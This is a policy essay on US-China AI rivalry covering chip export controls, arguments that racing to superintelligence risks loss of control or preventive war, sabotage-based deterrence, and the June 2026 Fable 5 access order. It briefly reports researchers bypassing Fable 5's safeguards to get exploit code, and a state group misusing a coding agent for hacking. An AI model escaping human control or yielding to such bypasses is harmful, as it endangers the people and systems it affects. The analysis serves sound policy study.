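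Nvidia's first H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). In the following quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same family. On 17 November Kress, who briefly ran the company between Huang's resignation and his return, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

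The same article repeats a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's China sales for the two quarters total at most $3.3 billion, enough to buy about 165,000 H200s at $20,000 each, which is a low price for the chip. Either the count is too high or buyers got many of the chips through sales that Nvidia does not include in its China figure. For the mainland itself, the reports support a total in the tens of thousands.

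Chinese companies behaved roughly as Huang predicted, applying for American chips and taking what they could get. But the Chinese government held back the imports even though its own companies were short of computing power, so Huawei still got a protected market. This weakens the dependence argument, because Chinese companies can come to depend on American chips only if Beijing lets them.

This is not a perfect test. By then, Nvidia had begun shipping chips two generations newer than the H200. In *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony that June, David Feith (2026), a former official now at the Hudson Institute, suggested several motives for Beijing's resistance. He thought some people there might want to make Chinese laboratories rely on Huawei. Others might be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, or already getting better chips through smuggling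 and overseas data centres. The offer also came after three years of controls. Beijing might have been willing to accept dependence in 2021 and refused it in 2026 because of what happened in between. If so, selling now cannot restore that willingness.

### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Feith rejects the backfire argument outright. He says China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without comparable American controls to provoke it. Like Anthropic, he also points out that China's drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules.

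Chinese state funding supports him on timing. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan and launched its *Made in China 2025* industrial plan a year later. A second fund followed in October 2019 with about 204 billion yuan, and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion, or roughly $47 billion. The second fund was nearly half again as large as the first, and the third was about two thirds larger than the second, so growth sped up after the 2022 controls, but not sharply. These figures are a crude measure because they leave out local subsidies and companies' own spending. Washington had also restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019, so only the first fund clearly came before American pressure on Chinese chip buyers.

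The bigger change after 2022 was probably in who bought Chinese chips. A subsidy can pay for a factory, but a new chip also needs customers who will put up with its faults, report them and write software for it. Before the controls, a company like Tencent had little reason to do this for Huawei when it could order from Nvidia. American rules cut off the best alternative to Huawei's chips, and from 2025 Beijing's import limits restricted some of the others. The backfire argument therefore seems right that the controls pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic chips, an effect that subsidy figures alone would not show.

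Design also changed. Chatham House cites DeepSeek, which got strong results from limited hardware, and the phone Huawei released in 2023 with an advanced chip that American officials had not expected.

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 reveals little about the stricter chip export rules that followed in October 2023. The company said it trained its V3 model on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until then. Phenomenal World argues that the controls failed whether DeepSeek did without American chips or got them despite the ban, but this overlooks the possibility that DeepSeek may have used chips that were sold legally.

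The export controls that gave Huawei customers also denied it the machines and memory it needs to serve them, and China still buys most of its chipmaking equipment abroad. The controls have probably made China try harder to make chips but, so far, produce fewer than it would have with free access to foreign tools. It is still unclear which effect will be larger over ten or fifteen years.

The cost to American companies is easier to measure. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, follows American suppliers after Washington put their Chinese customers under export controls. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. They also tended to drop Chinese customers that the controls did not cover. The economists found no sign that supply chains moved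 to the United States or to friendly countries. The report is decent support for Triolo on costs, but it does not measure what happened to Chinese chipmaking.

Nvidia's experience since then looks very different. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, double the figure a year earlier, with licensed sales to China making up about 2%. In August, Huang said growth would be much higher without constraints. When a company cannot make enough chips to meet demand, the chips it does not sell to China mostly go to buyers elsewhere, so withholding them costs it little. That could change if the AI boom ends, and toolmakers would find it harder to replace lost sales because they have fewer other customers.

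### The American stack and Chinese models abroad

The programme extends beyond sales to China. The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 proposed to export the full American AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". An executive order that month required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete packages, from chips and cloud services to models, security and applications, with help from federal lenders. A government that lacks the engineers to assemble a system could then buy one ready-made, and Chinese suppliers would find it harder to win its business later.

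Many who favour strict controls on China, including Feith and Anthropic, support this part. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a *Declaration on AI Opportunity* under Pax Silica, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, and in July Washington made it easier to export Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. But signing a declaration does not commit a country to buying American technology, and the Emirates told Axios that their goal was "strategic autonomy".

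Chinese developers give their models away. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compared this with Huawei's success in selling cheap telecoms networks, and told a June panel that China often offers the supporting infrastructure at little or no cost too. After Washington restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Saif Khan, another former official, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin.

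These are forecasts, but download counts give some evidence of whose models people use. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%. Downloads are a weak measure of use, since one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a hobbyist may download ten and never use them. They also leave out closed models such as ChatGPT, from which American companies earn most of their money.

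Chinese models also have users in the United States. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, and called it good, fast and cheap. Airbnb is only one company, but its reasons fit the pattern Goujon and colleagues described, in which American firms save expensive frontier models for hard tasks.

This adoption is evidence that China can win market share with models that trail the frontier, but not that it can do the same with chips. Anyone can copy a model for almost nothing, while Huawei has to manufacture every chip. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei would make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A company that cannot meet demand at home has little to export, even at low prices. Huang's fear of a world running on Huawei therefore seems unlikely to come true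 in the next few years.

A customer abroad can also run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips, and many do. Nvidia then keeps its market share while OpenAI and Anthropic lose theirs. Feith argues that selling more chips to China would make this worse, because Chinese developers would use them to build better models and cloud services to sell to other countries. "American market share" therefore covers both chips and models, and the companies selling them have conflicting interests, which partly explains why Nvidia and Anthropic give Washington opposite advice.

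## The case that trying to secure a lead is dangerous

Amodei and Huang both think the United States should stay ahead in AI, but they disagree about how. Some philosophers, security scholars and AI safety researchers think that trying to get decisively ahead is itself the main danger. They start from what supporters of a race believe, including that AI could become very powerful, and try to show that anyone who believes this should not want to race.

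### Steal or strike

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin with two assumptions they find in Aschenbrenner and other supporters of a race. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman ask what a government that believed both would do if its rival were about to win, without arguing that either assumption is true.

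An advantage over a nuclear power is decisive only if it removes that power's ability to retaliate, perhaps by locating all its submarines and missile launchers. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has to act before that happens, because afterwards it will be at the winner's mercy. One option is to have its spies copy the leader's research or model weights. If they succeed, it keeps pace, and the leader has in effect paid for both projects. Soviet spies stole research from the original Manhattan Project in a similar way.

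If the leader's security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival can still turn to sabotage or force. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States would not start an all-out nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to destroy in one attack. The isolated, guarded data centres that Aschenbrenner wanted might therefore be more vulnerable to missiles even if they kept spies out.

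Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack the leader, and reject them all. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race either. The leader might hide its project, but construction and electricity use on that scale are hard to conceal. Or the rival might refrain from attacking because it expects to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

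Preventive war is the most speculative step in this argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not do enough damage. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the temptation to strike would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Rendall and colleagues also worry that both sides might enter a crisis over Taiwan expecting to win, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

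The argument also depends on superintelligence arriving in a leap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it will. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task.) They suggest that a lead of one model generation may not be enough to dominate a rival. A state might need to be fifteen generations ahead, and theft or sabotage could prevent it from ever getting that far ahead. This weakens the case for both racing and a preventive strike. If AI improves gradually, a lead of a year or two may be valuable without threatening anyone's survival. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

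Amodei's entente plan went further by aiming for military superiority. Katzke and Futerman think such statements give Beijing and Moscow good reason to worry.

### Why winning may not help

Even if the leader avoids both theft and war, it will own a system that can overpower the armed forces of a great power. If the leader loses control of that system, its own armed forces will not be able to stop it. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that people who believe AI can give a decisive advantage should expect a higher risk, because getting that far ahead would probably require AI to improve extremely fast. Methods that control one generation of models might then fail on the next before anyone could replace them.

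Tegmark made the same point more bluntly in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 reply to the entente plan. He called the race to build superintelligence a suicide race because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, even the winner loses if anyone builds a system that nobody can control. He still favoured developing "tool AI", systems that do useful work and stay under human control, and he thought the United States and China would each want binding safety standards at home for their own protection.

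Whether governments would hold back depends on how likely each thinks disaster is. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington sees a 10% chance that its own project will escape control and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. Washington regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so it builds, even though it knows it is risking human extinction. A government that fears the technology will therefore hold back only if it also expects its rival to do the same.

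Supporters of a lead hope to use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the US government would do this, because the Trump administration wants AI dominance and has shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a bad result is useful only if the developer can then stop, which racing makes harder. Some dangers also have political solutions, such as laws and treaties, and faster AI research does little to speed up legislatures.

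Finally, a decisive weapon would make a coup easier in the winning country, because the company, agency or president controlling it would have an advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think a race adds to this danger because governments would run it quickly and in secret. Their argument weakens the claim that an American victory would protect democracy, though it does not make a Chinese victory more attractive.

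### Whether anyone can afford to stop first

Many supporters of a race accept that it is dangerous but think that holding back would be worse. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this model and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, and only their order matters.

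| Argument so far | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Always race |
| Add the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Always race |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race, unless certain that the rival will hold back |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

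The final row is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so an agreement can last if each expects the other to keep it. Katzke and Futerman reach the same result with different numbers.

The third row shows how much the conclusion depends on cooperation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at that point, but it still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Only the last change, from 3 to 5, gives a state a positive reason for restraint, and it represents the benefits of agreements that mostly do not exist yet.

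The payoffs also determine how much trust a state would need. With those in the final row, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is one in nine, and they conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

That conclusion is too optimistic because both calculations give 0 to a state that holds back while its rival races. If a government regards that outcome as conquest and puts it at minus 10, the final row requires about 85% confidence that the rival will also hold back. This is why critics say that restraint without verification rewards cheating. The more decisive superintelligence would be, the more dangerous the race becomes, but a treaty also becomes harder to rely on because a rival's cheating would do more damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum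 do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race.

Like Katzke and Futerman, they do want verification, and think it is feasible because frontier training needs huge data centres that are visible to satellites. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could add further checks. Inspections often fail because they reveal military secrets along with violations, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

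That looks doubtful in 2026. The companies that train frontier models also sell them to the public, and those models increasingly help to build their successors. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing, which is much more intrusive than counting buildings. Better algorithms will also reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually be possible on widely available hardware, so an agreement based on watching large data centres might only work temporarily.

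It also matters whether China is racing now. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that it is, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Beijing's reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips is some further evidence that it isn't racing. A government desperate to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips unless, as Feith suspects, its companies already had better ones. But outsiders would see much the same thing if China had a secret programme.

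### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They also expect states to attack a rival that is about to gain total dominance, but they hope to make the threat of attack stabilising. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

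Hendrycks and colleagues think every major power would have a reason to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeded. The project would endanger everyone if it escaped control, and its owners could dominate everyone else if it did not. A rival could begin by secretly degrading a training run, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centre. They argue that a government that expects sabotage gains little by seeking a monopoly, so it should not try. This differs from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, because the sabotage itself would remove the danger.

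Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation largely exists already, because sabotaging a data centre is much easier than building one. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear what would provoke each level of response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation includes strict chip controls, tracking chips after sale and protecting model weights, and is aimed mainly at terrorists and small pariah states. Competitiveness includes making advanced chips at home in case of war over Taiwan and adopting AI in the armed forces. The plan therefore uses many of the same tools as Anthropic's, and it is also meant to keep the West at the forefront. Unlike Anthropic's, it is meant to stop any country from getting so far ahead that others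 fear for their survival. It is hard to tell from the paper where an acceptable lead ends and an intolerable one begins.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study, but they have several objections:

- Sabotage can stop a large training run but not the spread of better algorithms and chips, so deterrence would probably delay superintelligence without preventing it.
- Each side has to know that the other considers the project intolerable. A government that missed the message might go ahead and provoke an attack.
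- A state might bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden training run was under way there.
- States might build AI systems to fight their rivals, and such systems could be more inclined to seek power.

Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals on signalling and transparency partly address the worries about mistakes. They address the spread of algorithms less well, although a delay would still be useful if governments used the time to prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear war.

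Defensive security creates a further problem for MAIM. If laboratories become very good at keeping intruders out, rivals can no longer sabotage them quietly and can only use missiles. A government might then do nothing, which would end the deterrence, or start with the most dangerous step. Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights to be well protected, but they also want rivals to be able to disable AI projects. These aims are compatible up to a point, since a secure laboratory may still depend on an exposed power supply. However, each improvement in security could make the threat harder to carry out without violence.

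### What opponents of a race would keep

These arguments are compatible with guarding model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues make information security central to their strategy, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want states to work together to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users. Katzke and Futerman are warier because they think strong security around a race to superintelligence is likely to provoke an attack. The same security would not be threatening if it protected a model that both countries had agreed to permit.

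Opponents of a race object much more to denying a rival chips to get decisively ahead, and to coalitions that exist for that purpose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing competitors down as one of the two priorities of a racing state. But they do not reject all economic pressure, since they mention severe sanctions as a possible penalty for breaking an agreement. A chip embargo would fit their approach if China could end it by accepting inspections, but it would look like racing if China could do nothing to end it.

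### Beijing's position and the November meeting

China also officially rejects denial and exclusive blocs. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry published in October 2023, opposes both exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. This principle suits China, the target of most chip controls, though Beijing's own restrictions on minerals conflict somewhat with it. China's language on safety is close to that of the researchers who oppose racing. In September 2026 it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

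That month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the AI incident hotline, which both governments confirmed (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also planned regular talks on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The talks had begun by 11 November, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

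The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account does not specifically mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes.

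A promise to keep humans involved could reduce the risk of an accidental war, if both armed forces honour it. It does not limit how capable either country's models may become, and neither has announced inspections. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

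Washington had announced its new limits on remote access to chips three days before the meeting. The controls evidently did not prevent the two governments from talking, or from agreeing on something that required little of either. A limit on frontier training would be far harder to agree on. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

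## The partner states' case for keeping their own options

Most governments have no frontier AI lab of their own. They buy access to American models, and some host companies that make the chipmaking machinery and memory chips those models depend on. These governments care who leads in AI, but they worry more about whether the leader will keep supplying them.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence, mainly because of hacking. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Defenders can use similar tools. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database that only attackers had known about, in time for its developers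 to fix it. A country is therefore at a growing disadvantage if its attackers have the best models and its defenders do not. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that the danger is mostly in the future. Most break-ins still exploit unpatched systems and default passwords, and they think a poor country would protect itself better by fixing those than by training models.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic had already given organisations, including power and water suppliers, in more than 15 countries access to Mythos, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

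On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

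The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, the order kept very little from hostile hackers, and allied users lost a great deal.

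With the order, the Commerce Department also treated access to a model as an export for the first time, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), though it had said in three advisory opinions that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The order rested partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied equally to Canadians. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

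Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick loosened the order on 26 June, writing that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 without a licence, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign staff, but did not yet include allied governments. On 30 June the US government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to partners abroad.

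Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* points out that the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. OpenAI also had to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages that June because of government concerns. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects Washington to move towards letting different countries have different versions of the same American model.

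### How the allies reacted

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations talked with Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use the restricted models. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier AI but called its response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He asked the United States to share access and warned that American AI companies could lose value if access was switched on and off. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

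In *AI takes centre stage at G7*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, challenged reporters to find "a more trusted partner than Europe". Politicians from Macron's party to the French and Dutch far right called for AI sovereignty, meaning national control over the AI a country relies on. The order also affected America's closest intelligence allies. Dragoman notes that members of the Five Eyes alliance had spent months obtaining Mythos for their agencies and banks.

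The day after the cut-off, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone could run it across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Japan's Sakana promoted one as free of export-control risk. Lawfare treats all three as responses to Washington, but the order can have influenced only their timing and advertising, because training such models takes longer than a day or two. Chinese models were already popular. In early June they took four of the top five places on OpenRouter, a site that offers hundreds of models.

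Allied governments were angry but stayed aligned with the United States. The European Union and several of its members joined Pax Silica in late June, while the order was still in force. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could, adding, "We'll build around what we can't."

The distrust may last longer than the order did. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of internet traffic. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026), he recalls President Obama reassuring Americans that the programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed everyone else. Washington later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the EU's highest court still struck down two transatlantic data agreements.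 An order that treats AI users differently by nationality invites the same reaction.

### What a smaller state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between training a frontier model and running a good one. They think only the United States and China can train frontier models. The cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020, and they expect single runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, compared with about five megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

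The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have slightly fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. Some countries can spend more but remain dependent. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, yet it relies on American chips and had to accept limits on cooperating with China to get them.

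A determined state can always build last year's model, because better algorithms keep making it cheaper to match. It can also do several cheaper things:

| Form of control | What a state would do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Operate its own data centres with open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
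| Data and law | Control the data that models use, and have the legal power to audit them | Modest |
| National models | Adapt open-weight models to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Evaluate models independently and train people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are Woodward and Rogoyski's own rough estimates, but the first one looks plausible. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model it announced in July 2026. At the cluster prices above, that hardware would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, so $100 million would buy enough to run thirty to fifty copies. That might be enough for ministries, hospitals and the power grid, though not for a whole economy. Small countries can also share the cost, as European states already do with supercomputers.

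Such a fallback would be useful but second-rate. In July, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Defenders need much the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do. But much defensive work, such as sorting logs and deciding what to patch first, does not require a frontier model.

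Governments cannot count on new open-weight models either. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing them, and in July Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to store the weights themselves, own enough machines to run them, and regularly practise switching over.

A state still has to negotiate for access to frontier AI. One recommendation is to ask producer governments for published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Such terms would have helped in June, when Washington at first offered none of them. But the partner would still depend on the government that can cut off its access.

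### The Galileo precedent

Europe has faced this problem before, with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, while Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

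Russia and China were rivals of the United States and had good reason not to depend on its satellites. Europe is the better comparison, because it had been an American ally for decades and still paid for a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even harder to trust, since private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their home government.

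The economics are much less favourable for AI. A navigation system stays useful for years, and Europe's did not have to be better than the American one, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model. Galileo is good evidence that allies will want an alternative to American AI, but weaker evidence that they can build one.

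### Making the leader need its partners

Leicht thinks the allies could together afford the $500 billion but probably won't spend it. In an interview with Reed (2026), recorded a week after the June order, he said the project would need around three million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and, at least at first, American coding agents. Washington would have little reason to supply either to a project designed to escape its control. He still called an allied frontier model the only certain protection against being cut off, and estimated that every six months of delay would cost about $100 billion more.

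He would rather see allies make themselves useful to the United States. For example, an ally could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for contracts guaranteeing it access to frontier models. The host can cut off the power if a company breaks its promise, leaving the company with an idle data centre. If Washington orders companies to cut off the ally's access to the models, it has to face angry American companies with money at stake.

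Leicht made this proposal in *Cut Off* in May, a month before the order. He predicted that access would become scarce, partly because every additional AI user takes up chips that could serve someone else, whereas another ordinary software licence costs its seller almost nothing. He also expected governments to restrict dangerous models, and thought Washington might use access as leverage in unrelated disputes.

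The June episode supports the forecast but shows a weakness in the remedy. Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A French data centre running the model would presumably have had to stop too, whatever its contract said. The contract would have given American companies a stronger reason to lobby against the order, but they would still have had to obey it.

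Leicht also proposes that partner states control things that will remain scarce when AI is plentiful. A model can suggest a new medicine or material, but someone still has to test and manufacture it. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at this work, and Brookings also considers industrial AI the most realistic opportunity for middle-sized powers. If American companies needed these partners to turn their models into products, Washington would hurt those companies by cutting the partners off.

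The partners already have some of this leverage through chipmaking. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that they pool it to negotiate for access to frontier AI before they consider spending $500 billion on a model. Negotiating would be cheaper, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be risking their own industries partly for the benefit of countries with less to offer. The United States could also retaliate in other areas. Leicht mentions tariffs and intelligence sharing over Ukraine, and accepts that Washington would still have the stronger bargaining position and a reason to build replacement factories at home.

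Leicht agrees with Woodward and Rogoyski more than their conclusions suggest. He also recommends secure domestic data centres for sensitive work and a second-tier allied developer, such as France's Mistral, as a fallback. He objects to governments that mistakenly see such a developer as a way to reach the frontier. They may keep funding it for years, then force their own companies to use its inferior products. That would hurt the partners most, but it would also weaken the American-led coalition by diverting money from the supply chain, where the partners are strong.

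### Dealing with both sides

Some countries don't want to choose a supplier. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists alignment with one of the two AI powers as one possible strategy, but warns that an aligned country is not hedging, because its access depends on a single supplier remaining willing and able to provide it for many years.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have enough technical ability and political freedom to work with both powers. Tran describes three strategies. A state can delay commitments until it is clearer whose technology and rules will prevail, align with one power on only some matters, or act as a go-between, helping countries with different AI rules to recognise each other's tests and certificates.

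Delay makes sense when a wrong choice could lock a country into chips or rules that it later regrets. But if Leicht is right, catching up gets harder the longer a country waits. Tran argues that the go-between role is valuable because the United States and China cannot easily check each other's AI systems, so a third country with trusted auditors could do it for them. So far there is little sign that they want this. Trump and Xi agreed on their incident hotline directly, and neither has announced any inspections by an outsider.

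Washington can also make hedging difficult, as the Emirates found when they accepted limits on working with China. They have since financed a supercomputer in India, which the two countries share. Neither is a main AI power, and the machine runs on American chips.

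## How much computing power export controls keep from China

Anthropic's case for a lasting American lead depends on China staying short of chips, while Huang expects Chinese companies to make up the shortage themselves. Both claims depend on how much compute China has and where it comes from. No government publishes a full count, so researchers estimate the total from company accounts, customs records, court documents and satellite images.

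According to Epoch AI's customs data, which provide the broadest figures, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 as 78%. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a much smaller share of compute because its chips are weaker on average.

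### China's compute by source

In spring 2026 a newsletter on Chinese technology policy tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates, in H100-equivalents:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
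| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

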